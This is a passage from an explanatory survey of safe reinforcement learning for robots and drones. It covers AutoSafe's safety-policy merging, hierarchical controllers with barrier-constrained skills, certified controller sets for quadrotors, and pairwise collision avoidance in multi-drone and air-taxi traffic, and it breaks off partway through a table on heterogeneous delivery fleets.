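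AdaLam did much better in tests by its inventors, Tian and colleagues. It had no failures in the first 100 training episodes on any of four tasks: two versions of glucose control, a chemical reactor and a cart-pole. Their safety policy was a model predictive controller, which simulates several steps ahead and chooses actions that keep the predicted states within limits. Such a controller is more capable than a fixed formula, and none of the four tasks was as complex as flying a quadrotor. AdaLam's poor results in the other tests therefore don't rule out learned mixing weights, but they do show that such weights can perform poorly without a hard trigger.

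### Where to put the trigger

The hard trigger can also be set inside the ellipsoid, before its edge. Cao and colleagues tested five thresholds for the safety margin on the quadrotor. The safety policy takes full control only at the edge if the threshold is 0, and is always in control if it is 1.

| Threshold | AutoSafe return | AutoSafe violations | Switching return | Switching violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
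| 0 | 498.0 | 1.0 | 142.9 | 53.6 |
| 0.25 | 564.0 | 0.2 | 13.9 | 30.4 |
| 0.5 | 740.8 | 0 | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.75 | 693.8 | 0 | 22.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0 | 11.2 | 0 |

The main results use a threshold of 0.5 for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot, and 0 for the cart-pole and glucose control. AutoSafe did best on the quadrotor at 0.5, but it also beat hard switching by a wide margin at 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

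AutoSafe had a few violations at the lower thresholds, so the certified region wasn't completely safe in practice. The certificate applies to a linear model, but a real or realistically simulated quadrotor is nonlinear. The drone can also cross the region's edge in the time between two commands. Triggering the safe action earlier adds a safety margin for both problems but gives the task policy a smaller region to use.

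That trade-off was clearest for the four-legged robot. Raising AutoSafe's threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduced average violations from one to zero, but also reduced the return from 3,485 to 1,479. Hard switching at 0.75 also had no violations and achieved a higher return of 1,970, so gradual merging isn't always better.

Hard switching doesn't always stall on the quadrotor either. At a threshold of 0, its mean return was 142.9 with a standard deviation of 297. Four runs near 10 and one near 675 would give those figures. If so, one run learned to fly to the target and the other four learned almost nothing, similar to the mix of successes and failures in Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole runs.

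### What AutoSafe needs from its designer

AutoSafe requires a model of the system and a safety policy certified on that model. If the model is too cautious, the safe set shrinks and the task policy can explore less. If it is not cautious enough, the safety policy's guarantee may not hold.

A small change in weight can cause this. Kushwaha and Biron tested their filter on a quadrotor in the simulator that AutoSafe's quadrotor task is based on. Making the drone 5% heavier caused it to drop below its minimum altitude in every episode of two three-dimensional tasks. Replacing the filter's learned model with a far more accurate one made no difference. The simulated motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of that. The test did not include AutoSafe's safety policy, but that policy also has to work within the motors' limits.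 A parcel could change a delivery drone's weight by more than 5%.

AutoSafe's main quadrotor task was also a simple test of collision avoidance. The drone had to stay inside a box 10 metres wide, 10 metres long and 5 metres high. Its target was 2.5 metres from the nearest side, and the box contained no obstacles.

The only hardware test used a cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, ran the policy 50 times a second while a workstation trained it and sent updates. In three runs, performance improved and λ fell over time, and Cao and colleagues report that the cart-pole operated safely. These runs are evidence that AutoSafe can learn on a physical machine from the start. They did not test hard switching on the same machine, so whether merging works better than hard switching on hardware is unknown.

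### Moving obstacles

Cao and colleagues extended AutoSafe to obstacles in two further simulations. Whenever an obstacle's relative position changes, the software adapts the original ellipsoid with a formula instead of solving a new optimisation problem.

In the cart-pole version, two moving objects limited how much of the track the cart could use, and the cart's target also moved. The quadrotor version had one stationary obstacle. The software represented each face of the obstacle as a flat boundary and updated these boundaries as the drone moved. In the example flights, the obstacle was placed at random, and the drone went around it and reached its goal.

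The paper reports no violation rate or comparison with another method for either simulation. The cart-pole had no violations in the episode shown, but a single episode is weak evidence of reliability.

Moving obstacles also weaken the guarantee, because a safe set can shrink faster than the safety policy can react. Suppose the drone between the two walls is hovering 1.9 metres from the centre, just inside its safe set, when both walls start closing in at 1 metre per second. After 0.2 seconds, the walls are 1.8 metres from the centre, but the safety policy has moved the drone only about 3 centimetres inward, so the nearer wall has already reached it. To prevent this, the safe set would have to account for how fast the walls can move, and the safety policy would have to start pulling the drone inward earlier.

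## Hierarchies whose lower-level skills are safe

AutoSafe's task policy can propose any action, so the safety policy has to counteract the dangerous ones. A hierarchical controller can avoid this by restricting its higher-level policy to skills that already obey the safety constraints. In principle, the higher-level policy could then choose skills at random without causing a collision, and training would only have to teach it to complete the mission.

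### Driving skills with built-in barriers

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) builds such a hierarchy for simulated cars in heavy traffic. Each car has five skills: cruising, speeding up, yielding, changing to the left lane and changing to the right lane. A higher-level policy picks a skill based on what the car observes. The car follows that skill until it finishes or runs out of time, and then the policy picks again.

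The higher-level policy learns from the combined reward of all the cars, which covers progress, travel time, energy use, lane-keeping and collisions. Each skill instead learns from a reward for driving smoothly, staying near the centre of the lane and matching the skill's target speed and heading.

The barrier constraints enter inside the skills. At every time step, the active skill chooses the car's acceleration and steering, a, by solving a quadratic program, which in simplified form is

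minimise aᵀHa + Fᵀa + φe

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh for every nearby car, obstacle and road edge

and dV/dt ≤ −ηV + e

Here h is the safety margin, and V measures how far the car is from the skill's target, for example as the squared error in its speed. The last constraint pushes the car toward the target, but the program can relax it by raising e, which incurs a penalty. It can't relax the barrier constraints, so they take priority over the target when the two conflict. A neural network sets H, F, φ, α and η from the car's observations, so training can change how a skill drives but can't remove its constraints.

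Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second behind another at 8, and the higher-level policy picks "speed up". The required gap is 1.5 metres for each metre per second of the car's own speed, so h = D − 1.5v, where D is the actual gap and v is the car's speed. With α = 1, the car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared when the gap is 20 metres. At the same speeds, it may not accelerate at all when the gap is 17 metres, and it has to brake when the gap is 16 metres, even though the active skill is still "speed up".

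Ahmad and colleagues prove that a car stays safe under any choice of skills if it starts safe and its commands always satisfy the barrier constraints. The proof doesn't establish that such commands always exist for a car with limited brakes and several neighbours. It also relies on the constraints' simple model of a car's steering and speed, while the simulator uses a more detailed physics engine. The network also adjusts the size of the safety zone around each car. The only stated limits on its settings are that they stay positive and below a maximum, so in principle training could make the zone too small.

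### Safety and travel time in traffic

The tests covered five road layouts with 15 to 40 cars at the start. A car succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. Of the four competing methods in the table, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO limit average safety cost during training, while CoPo and MFPO learn to coordinate traffic using a collision penalty.

| Layout | HMARL-CBF | CoPo | MFPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
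|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99% | 48% | 43% | 34% | 32% |
| Intersection | 97% | 73% | 59% | 8% | 17% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 80% | 85% | 2% | 23% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 75% | 48% | 6% | 16% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

A heavier collision penalty did not bring the other methods up to HMARL-CBF's success rate. In the bottleneck, multiplying the safety penalties by 10 lowered CoPo's success rate from 75% to 66%. For a method in which each car learns independently, success rose from 9% to 58% at five times the original penalty, then fell to 18% at ten times. However, HMARL-CBF also started with a vehicle model and hand-designed skills that the other methods lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy.

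The safer cars were often faster too. Ahmad and colleagues divide average travel time by the success rate, which makes crash-prone methods look slower. Without that division, HMARL-CBF's cars took about 163 steps at the merge, compared with 321 for CoPo's. At the roundabout they were slower, taking about 399 steps compared with 343 for MFPO's, though crashes cut some of MFPO's trips short.

Replacing the skills with versions without barrier constraints reduced success to 14% at the intersection and zero elsewhere. The constraints were therefore essential, but they didn't make every choice of skills safe in practice. When the higher-level policy chose skills at random, success fell to 94% at the merge, 68% at the roundabout and 65% in the bottleneck. The paper doesn't report collisions separately, so some of these failures may be cars that got stuck. But when Ahmad and colleagues narrowed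 the lanes at the intersection, some cars hit the road edge, which the guarantee is supposed to rule out.

The learned settings also mattered. With the settings fixed at extreme values, success was 52% at the merge and 0% on the other four layouts. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which covers any settings for which the program has a solution.

### Replacing the optimiser with a constraint manifold

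Solving a quadratic program for every robot at every step makes training slow. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the optimiser with a direct formula. Its method, HMM, also removes all learning from the lower level. Every eight time steps, the higher-level policy gives each robot a subgoal, which is a target position near its current one. One fixed controller steers the robot toward the subgoal, and another makes the command safe.

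The second controller keeps track of how much room, μ, remains before the robot breaks each constraint. If h is the required distance from an obstacle minus the actual distance, then the robot is safe when h ≤ 0, and

h + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The combinations of state and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. Every point on this surface is safe, so the controller only allows motion along it. The controller also makes μ change at a rate proportional to a function that is zero when μ is zero, so the remaining room shrinks more and more slowly as the robot approaches the limit and never runs out.

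Suppose a drone follows velocity commands instantly and is approaching a wall at speed v. If the function is simply μ, then motion along the surface requires v + μw = 0, where w is an internal command that controls how fast the room changes. Every pair (v, w) that satisfies this lies along the direction (μ, −1). When that direction is scaled to length 1, the drone approaches the wall at μ/√(1 + μ²) times the commanded speed. This is 83% of the commanded speed with 1.5 metres of room, 45% with 0.5 metres, 10% with 0.1 metres, and zero with none.

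For robots with momentum, Guo and colleagues add the stopping distance to the required distance. For two robots, they assume that both will brake. If the robots are closing at 4 metres per second and each can brake at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 2 metres, compared with 4 metres if only one braked. This lets robots pass closer together, but the assumption could fail if one robot runs different software.

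Guo and colleagues prove that if every robot starts on its constraint manifold and uses this controller, no robot ever breaks a constraint. The proof uses V = ½‖h + μ‖² to measure distance from the manifold. V starts at zero, and the controller cancels every influence that could raise it, including the movements of other robots. This requires each robot to know its neighbours' exact positions and velocities and to be able to carry out the resulting command. A robot moving in two dimensions can also be at the limit of at most two constraints at once, which matters when the constraints for several neighbours conflict.

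### Fixed safety, learned coordination

In simulation, fewer than 2% of robots broke a constraint. Guo and colleagues attribute these violations to four departures from the proof:

- The controller acts in time steps, while the proof assumes continuous control.
- Each robot considers only its three nearest neighbours.
- More constraints can be active than the robot has controls to satisfy them.
- Robots have to estimate their neighbours' states.

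They also tested the parts of the system separately. Each cell in the table gives the share of robots that stayed safe for a whole episode, then the share that also reached their goals.

| Task | Steering straight to the goal | With the safe controller | With learned subgoals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32% / 32% | 98% / 49% | 99.8% / 87% |
| Reach assigned goals | 62% / 60% | 99% / 71% | 99.7% / 72% |
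| Form a line | 33% / 33% | 97% / 48% | 99.7% / 86% |
| Reach assigned goals with car-like steering | 61% / 59% | 97% / 55% | 98.6% / 65% |
| Simplified drones | 74% / 40% | 99.6% / 43% | 99.8% / 94% |
| Detailed quadrotors | 74% / 74% | 98.6% / 95% | 99.9% / 99% |

The safe controller provides most of the safety, and the learned subgoals provide much of the success. For the robots with car-like steering, the safe controller alone slightly reduced success because robots that no longer crashed often got stuck. Learned subgoals more than made up for this, but they barely helped with the ordinary assigned goals. There, 28% of robots still failed to arrive, though almost all of those robots broke no constraints.

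HMM was trained with three robots and three obstacles, or six obstacles in the drone tasks. In tests with up to 21 robots or obstacles on a map of the same size, almost all of its robots stayed safe, while the competing learned methods became much less safe. One likely reason is that each robot's safe controller works the same way however many robots there are. The higher-level policy uses a graph neural network, which can take in any number of neighbours.

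On the same hardware, HMM would finish 200,000 training iterations in about 9.4 hours, compared with 137 hours for a version using a quadratic program. Guo and colleagues compared the two only on training speed, so it is unclear which kind of lower level is safer. They also note that their approach is less suited to tasks that require contact, such as moving objects.

### Choosing among certified controllers

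A designer can restrict the learner further by letting it choose only from a fixed list of controllers. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadrotor. Every tenth of a second, a learned policy picks one of 81 controllers, which differ in how strongly they react to errors in position and heading.

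Switching between controllers can make a drone unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose a stiff controller and a soft one each make the drone swing around its target, and the swing shrinks by 10% every quarter cycle. The drone starts 1 metre away. Under the stiff controller, it passes the target at 1.8 metres per second. If the soft controller takes over at that moment, it brakes so gently that the drone travels 3.24 metres past the target before it stops. A policy that kept switching at the wrong moments would make the swings keep growing.

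Tsai and colleagues rule this out by certifying all 81 controllers with the same Lyapunov function, V = zᵀPz, where z contains the drone's tracking errors. The safe set is every state with V ≤ ρ. At the edge of this set, V doesn't rise under any of the 81 controllers. Switching controllers changes neither the drone's state nor the formula for V, so V doesn't jump at a switch. Therefore no sequence of choices, including the random ones the learner makes while exploring, can take the drone out of the set. The overall controller needs no safety filter or dwell time between switches.

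An April 2026 version of the work, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), certified each controller with its own function. Separate functions don't rule out the growing swings in the example, so the proof did not fully support the claim that any sequence of controllers was safe. In tests, though, choosing controllers at random caused no unsafe flights in 40 attempts. The drone did fly less well, and it switched controllers an average of 987 times in ten seconds, compared with 27 for the trained policy.

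With the shared certificate, all 700 simulated flights that started at various points inside the safe set stayed there, including those with random switching. The certificate assumes an accurate model, no delays and motors that never reach their limits. When Tsai and colleagues added a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, the drone still stayed physically safe in every flight. With a policy choosing from a list of controllers without a shared certificate, it stayed safe in only 2% of flights. That second list also contained stiffer controllers, which tend to perform worse under delay, so the missing certificate may not be the cause of the difference. At 100 milliseconds, neither list was safe.

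The demonstration covers only hover regulation, with no obstacles. The drone flew about 1.1 metres to a new position and hovered there. In the certificate, "safe" means that tracking errors stay within set bounds. To prevent collisions, a planner would also have to keep the path farther from every obstacle than the largest position error the certificate allows.

### Safety rules at the top of the hierarchy

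*Rule-based High-Level Coaching for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ramezani and Voos, 2026) reverses the arrangement in a drone controller intended for search and rescue. The higher level is a fixed set of rules that the designer derives from a description of the mission, and the lower level is a policy that learns during the flight. The rules specify recommended actions, actions to avoid, and arbitration weights that depend on the situation.

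These rules advise the learned policy but do not bind it. Ramezani and Voos call the higher level an advisor and its output guidance. They tested it on two delivery tasks among obstacles, one with several goals and limited battery and the other with a moving target. The advice made early learning safer, mainly by reducing the number of flights that ended in collision. This helps a drone that has had little or no training before it flies, but it is weaker than a constraint on every command. If an action to avoid only scores lower, the policy can still choose it when the expected reward is high enough, as it can with a collision penalty.

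Even a binding rule at the higher level would have trouble preventing collisions by itself. If that level acts once a second, a drone flying at 7 metres per second covers 7 metres between decisions, and an obstacle may appear in that time. The lower level can check every command, but it usually looks only a short distance ahead, so it may keep the drone clear of walls while the battery runs too low for the flight home. Rules about battery charge or no-fly areas therefore fit better at the higher level, and collision constraints at the lower level.

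Some controllers check safety at both levels. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one for a simulated car in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*. The controller estimates the risk of each manoeuvre before the car begins it. If every option is too risky, it chooses the least risky one. If the risk rises during the manoeuvre, the controller can end it early and have the higher-level policy choose again.

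The lower-level check is less strict. When the risk is too high, the controller compares its own command, a cautious controller's command and all the commands in between, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. That value is based on reward, so the car can keep its original command even when the risk is too high.

### What the mission loses

Jin and colleagues object that a fixed set of skills limits what a higher-level policy can learn, because the policy can only combine existing skills and can't find the best action at each moment. Suppose all of a delivery drone's skills keep it at least 3 metres from buildings, and a customer wants a parcel on a balcony. No sequence of those skills can deliver it, so more training of the higher-level policy won't help. A slow-approach skill with a smaller margin would make the delivery possible, but the designer would have to foresee the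 need and show that the new skill is safe.

The size of this drawback depends on the skills. HMM's subgoals are more flexible than a short list of manoeuvres, because the higher-level policy can pick any nearby position. HMARL-CBF's cars have no skill for reversing, and some got stuck while changing lanes when the lanes were narrower than in training. Its skills could still be reused on other layouts. With skills trained only at the intersection, a new higher-level policy achieved a 96% success rate at both the merge and the roundabout, compared with 99% for skills trained on those layouts.

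The quadrotor had the least freedom, and learning improved its flight only slightly. Choosing among the 81 controllers gave an average hovering error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 for always using the middle one. A more varied list of controllers might allow a larger improvement, but it is harder to certify. Tsai and colleagues found a shared certificate for controllers whose response speeds ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times the standard setting. When they widened the range to 0.6 to 1.6, each controller was still stable by itself, but the same calculation found no shared certificate.

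## Several drones and conflicting safety constraints

A skill or filter that is safe around one neighbour may not be safe around two. From a safe state, a drone can always avoid a single neighbour, but doing so may make a collision with a second unavoidable. The cars in HMARL-CBF face this problem in dense traffic.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with Layered Safe MARL, which combines multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), where several robots learn in a shared environment, with a safety filter. The learned policy steers drones away from crowded encounters, and when one still occurs, the filter deals with the most urgent neighbour.

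### The leaky corner

Suppose three drones are in a row. The middle one is hovering, and the other two are 55 centimetres away on either side, approaching it at 0.3 metres per second. Each drone must stay at least 50 centimetres from the others and can accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared along each horizontal axis, the limits Choi and colleagues set for their Crazyflies.

If only the left and middle drones were there, the left one could brake while the middle one moved away. Together they would reduce their closing speed by 1 metre per second every second, so the gap would shrink by 0.3²/2 = 0.045 metres, leaving them 50.5 centimetres apart. The middle and right drones could do the same, and the outer two have plenty of room between them. Every pair is therefore in its safe set.

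With all three present, two of the drones will come within 50 centimetres of each other whatever they do, because the middle drone can't move away from both neighbours. Each outer drone needs 9 centimetres to stop, so the distance between the outer two falls from 110 centimetres to 92 at best, but the middle drone needs 100 to stay 50 from each. Moving sideways doesn't prevent this either, because no drone can move more than 9 centimetres sideways in the 0.6 seconds it takes to stop.

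The overlap of the pairwise safe sets contains every state in which each pair of drones could stay apart if no other drones were present. A "leaky corner" is a part of this overlap where a violation is still unavoidable. The example adapts a proof by Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*. They also considered a cautious designer who assumes that each robot can use only part of its braking for any one neighbour. If the designer assumes half, this construction no longer produces a leaky corner with three robots, but it does with a row of four. For any fixed fraction, a long enough row has a leaky corner.

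Safety constraints can conflict because drones have momentum. If drones could stop instantly, stopping would satisfy every constraint at once. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* proves that its team-wide filter always has a solution for such drones if they start in a safe state. For drones with momentum, the filter has to be able to relax its constraints.

Conflicts of this kind can be the main reason a filter fails. Wu and colleagues simulated warehouses where up to 32 robots moved among people who ignored them. Their filter tried to satisfy all of a robot's constraints, but 20% to 70% of episodes had a violation, depending on the scenario. All 466 violations they examined began within a second of a conflict, in which a robot could satisfy each constraint separately but not all of them together.

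### The pairwise safety value

For two drones in a joint state s, Layered Safe MARL uses the closest distance they will reach if both do their best to stay apart:

V(s) = max over both drones' commands of ( min over time of the distance between them )

In the example, V is 50.5 centimetres for the left and middle drones. The states in which V is below the required distance form the backward reachable tube, where no commands can prevent the pair from coming too close. The tube gets its name because the calculation starts from states in which the drones are already too close and works backward in time. The states outside the tube form the largest possible safe set for the pair.

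The filter's control barrier function is the barrier-value function B = V − r, where r is the required distance (half a centimetre in the example). V already accounts for speed, direction and limited acceleration, so the designer doesn't have to add a stopping distance by hand.

Choi and colleagues computed V for two air taxis in under an hour, before any flight. The calculation has five variables: relative position in two dimensions, relative heading, and both speeds. Adding a third taxi would raise the number of variables to nine, which is too many for a grid-based solver.

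### From the learned policy to the filter

Each drone repeats three steps, ten times a second in the case of the Crazyflies:

1. The learned policy proposes an acceleration, based on the drone's next waypoint and the neighbours within its observation range.
2. A prioritisation module calculates B for each neighbour and selects the one with the lowest value.
3. The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for that neighbour.

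The filter solves

minimise ‖aᵢ − aᵢ,task‖² + ‖aⱼ − aⱼ,task‖² subject to dB/dt ≥ −γB

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two drones' commands, and the label "task" marks the ones that their policies proposed. Each drone solves the same problem and carries out its own half of the answer. This works if both drones have selected each other. If drone 1 selects drone 2 but drone 2 selects drone 3, drone 1 is counting on a manoeuvre that drone 2 may not make.

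*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes considering only the least safe pair as a common simplification. This simplification avoids leaving the filter without a solution when the constraints for several neighbours conflict. It also ranks the safety constraints, because avoiding the most urgent neighbour takes strict priority over the mission, but the second neighbour has no influence on the correction.

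That gives avoiding the second neighbour a lower priority than the mission. Among the commands that are safe for the first neighbour, the filter picks the one closest to the policies' proposals, even if another would leave more room for the second. A full lexicographic order would put avoiding the second neighbour ahead of the mission. In the row of three drones, the filter could move the middle drone away from the left one and toward the right one, then reverse the correction a tenth of a second later.

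### Penalising crowded encounters

The learned policy is meant to keep the drone out of situations where this ranking matters. To define these situations, Choi and colleagues compute a second value, V_worst, on the assumption that the neighbour does everything it can to cause a collision. The conflict range is the distance beyond which V_worst never falls below the required distance.

They prove that a drone can avoid all its neighbours if every pair that includes the drone is in that pair's safe set and at most one neighbour is within the conflict range. The drone cooperates with that neighbour, and each of the others can keep clear of the drone whatever it does.

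The 1-metre conflict range they list for the Crazyflies is shorter than this definition requires. If two drones 1 metre apart fly straight at each other at their top speed of 1 metre per second, they come within half a metre in about 0.3 seconds, even if both take the best possible evasive action. The range may still be useful as a training signal at lower speeds.

During training, the policy loses points only when at least two neighbours are within the conflict range. The penalty for each of them is

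max(0, r_conflict − D) × max(0, D × closing speed)

where D is the distance to the neighbour. Suppose one neighbour is 0.6 metres away, another is 0.8 metres away, and both are closing at 0.5 metres per second. The penalties are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, for a total of 0.2. If the second neighbour leaves the conflict range, the total drops to zero, even though the first is still approaching.

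A collision penalty would be less useful than the conflict penalty, which penalises the encounters that the filter may not be able to resolve. The filter already handles a single neighbour, so penalising every close pass would make the drone keep its distance unnecessarily.

### Introducing the filter gradually

A filter that is fully active from the start can stop the drones from exploring enough to learn their task. Choi and colleagues therefore leave out the filter and any safety penalty for the first half of training. They then turn the filter on with a required distance of zero and gradually raise that distance to its final value, scaling the conflict range with it. This requires a simulator, because nothing stops the drones from colliding early in training.

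They compared nine versions of the policy in 100 simulated episodes per scenario. In one scenario, six drones each had to pass through three waypoints, the first two of which were the same for all drones. Another reproduced the hardware test with three drones. Each table cell gives the average number of waypoints reached, the travel time, and how often a drone had several neighbours within its conflict range.

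| Training | Six drones | Three drones |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 2.11 / 29.2 s / 21.9% | 2.14 / 19.1 s / 16.2% |
| Conflict penalty, no filter | 2.26 / 28.6 s / 19.7% | 2.41 / 18.4 s / 14.9% |
| Full filter from the start | 2.20 / 29.1 s / 17.1% | 2.17 / 18.8 s / 13.4% |
| Gradual filter | 2.33 / 28.5 s / 16.9% | 2.78 / 16.1 s / 11.8% |
| Gradual filter, penalty for being too close | 2.27 / 28.9 s / 17.0% | 2.42 / 17.7 s / 15.0% |
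| Gradual filter, penalty for filter corrections | 1.74 / 31.3 s / 6.9% | 2.20 / 18.4 s / 8.6% |
| Gradual filter, conflict penalty | 2.42 / 28.6 s / 15.1% | 2.71 / 16.9 s / 10.8% |

Introducing the filter gradually made the clearest difference, especially with three drones. The conflict penalty helped somewhat with six drones. With three, it reduced conflicts slightly, but the drones took a little longer and reached slightly fewer waypoints. Penalising filter corrections, which fixed action aliasing in the cart-pole experiments, produced by far the fewest conflicts but made the drones too cautious to complete their routes.

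All nine versions flew with the filter on during the tests. None of them, including the one trained without regard for safety, violated the required distance, except in a third scenario where random starting positions sometimes put drones too close together. These tests therefore show how training affects efficiency, but they can't show that the learned policy makes the drones safer. The comparison also didn't include another way of choosing which neighbour to avoid.

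A further test used eight drones, twice as many as in training, arranged in two facing lines. With Layered Safe MARL, there were no violations in 25 episodes, and every drone reached its goal. Drones were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data with DG-PPO, which learns its own barrier function, and in 8.8% with a hand-designed barrier filter. Twenty-five episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 11% of episodes, so they do not establish Choi and colleagues' claim that their method "guarantees 100% safety" in this test.

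In a hardware test, three Crazyflies using a policy trained with the filter flew through two shared waypoints and landed in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from the others at its first waypoint and that drone had to go back. The paper gives only one time for each policy. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, and a laptop ran their policies.

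### Air taxis that cannot stop

Air taxis are harder to keep apart than quadrotors. The simulated air taxis had to fly at 60 knots or more to stay in the air, and they could accelerate and turn only slowly, so they often had to turn away to avoid each other. They were supposed to stay 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart.

Choi and colleagues simulated peak air taxi traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, with 25 episodes per method. Eight taxis merged into a single corridor in one scenario, and 16 flew along two crossing corridors in the other. According to the project's web page, *Layered-Safe-MARL* (2025), the filter was on in flight even for the policy trained without it. Each cell gives the average travel time, the share of the recorded data in which taxis were too close, and the share in which a taxi had several neighbours within its conflict range.

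| Training | Merging | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 675.6 s / 0.055% / 2.4% | 987.4 s / 0.058% / 2.1% |
| Gradual filter | 617.9 s / 0.042% / 5.5% | 780.5 s / 0.129% / 3.8% |
| Gradual filter, conflict penalty | 450.5 s / 0.021% / 3.2% | 660.8 s / 0.056% / 1.6% |

Every method violated the required 1,500-foot separation in both scenarios. At the crossing, the full method did so for roughly one second in every half hour of recorded flight. Such a violation is far less serious than a collision.

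The conflict penalty helped these vehicles more than it helped the quadrotors. Adding it halved violations at the merge, cut them by more than half at the crossing, and shortened the trips. At the merge, the full method had a higher conflict rate than the policy trained without safety, but its flights were so much shorter that the time in conflict was about 14 seconds per flight instead of 16. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few episodes and violations were so rare.

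Wu and colleagues' warehouse experiments provide separate evidence that learning can reduce conflicts. They trained a policy with their filter running and penalised it whenever the filter had no solution. The filter had no solution 18% to 41% less often with this policy than with a simple hand-designed controller using the same filter, and the share of episodes with a violation fell from 20–70% to 11–65%.

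### What the guarantee covers

Layered Safe MARL guarantees safety only for two drones that start in their pairwise safe set, follow the model, cooperate and have no other neighbours to avoid. Choi and colleagues state that there is no formal guarantee when more than two drones meet. Their theorem about the conflict range covers a single drone's encounters with its neighbours, but the neighbours' own manoeuvres could still interfere with one another. The conflict penalty discourages the policy from entering the conflict range but doesn't prevent it. The analysis is also limited to two dimensions.

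In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) give a stronger guarantee for three vehicles. They combine pairwise values with an optimisation that decides which vehicle should avoid which. The guarantee depends on every vehicle following these assignments. The method can also run with larger groups, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

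Another approach is to detect conflicts between constraints exactly and divide the avoidance work better. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compare the acceleration the constraints require with the acceleration the motors can produce. Suppose that in the row of three, both pairs must reduce their closing speed at the full 1 metre per second squared. Together, the two constraints require 2 metres per second squared. The middle drone contributes nothing to this sum, because accelerating away from one neighbour means accelerating toward the other. The outer drones can produce only 0.5 each, a total of 1, so no commands satisfy both constraints.

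Their test searches all weighted combinations of constraints for a shortfall like this. A solution exists exactly when no combination falls short. They use the same calculation to divide each shared constraint between robots so that the robot with the least room to spare has as much room as possible. In simulation, this reduced the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. However, the test covers only the current moment, so a drone can pass it while heading into a leaky corner.

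A learned barrier function can account for all of a drone's neighbours at once. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one with eight drones and uses it for more than 1,000. The paper proves that a single valid function makes a group of any size safe, but training produces only a candidate, which may not be valid everywhere.

### How airliners handle a third aircraft

Choi and colleagues modelled their layers on aviation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers that keep aircraft apart. Route and altitude rules come first, then instructions from air traffic control. Onboard collision avoidance is the last resort and is most active in the final minute before a possible collision.

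The system that large airliners must carry today is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It assumes that both aircraft will hold their current velocities and checks how soon and how closely they will pass. If the danger is great enough, it chooses an instruction for the pilot in two steps:

1. It predicts the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation.
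2. It picks the mildest instruction in that direction that still achieves the required separation, such as levelling off instead of descending.

According to earlier simulation studies cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one of the two aircraft carries it. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the hand-written rules with a policy computed in advance with dynamic programming. The policy accounts for uncertainty about the other aircraft's position and movements and balances safety against unnecessary alerts. Some versions for drones also give turning instructions.

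Choi and colleagues say that both systems rely on conflicts involving no more than two aircraft, which the earlier layers usually ensure. ACAS X can still respond to several threats, but it coordinates the aircraft in pairs, with messages that settle which one climbs and which descends. These messages can contradict each other. For example, if they require A to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, no set of altitudes satisfies all three.

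*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning to search for likely failures of ACAS X in simulation. It found near mid-air collisions in which all the aircraft received conflicting messages and none manoeuvred. The developers already knew of the problem, and such encounters are extremely rare. They would be more common in dense drone traffic without a controller to keep groups apart. Layered Safe MARL relies on its learned policy to do this, but a policy trained to avoid crowded encounters provides weaker assurance than fixed routes and air traffic control.

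### Fleets with different policies

All the drones in Layered Safe MARL run the same policy and filter, but delivery companies sharing a city's airspace would probably keep their software private. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated two such companies, each flying ten drones over a suburb of Dallas. The routes were about 10.3 kilometres long, with two merging points and a crossing. Every three seconds, each drone chose to slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

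Each company trained its own policy on a weighted sum of rewards, with no safety filter. A near mid-air collision (within 100 metres) removed both drones from the simulation. In the mixed-hardware tests, company A's drones were faster and could sense other drones from farther away. The rule-based policy was hand-designed.

| Company A's policy / company B's policy | Near mid-air collisions per episode | Successful flights, of 20 | Mission time, A / B |
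|---|---|---|---|
| *A has stronger drones* | | | |
| Rules / rules | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.88 / 7.13 min |
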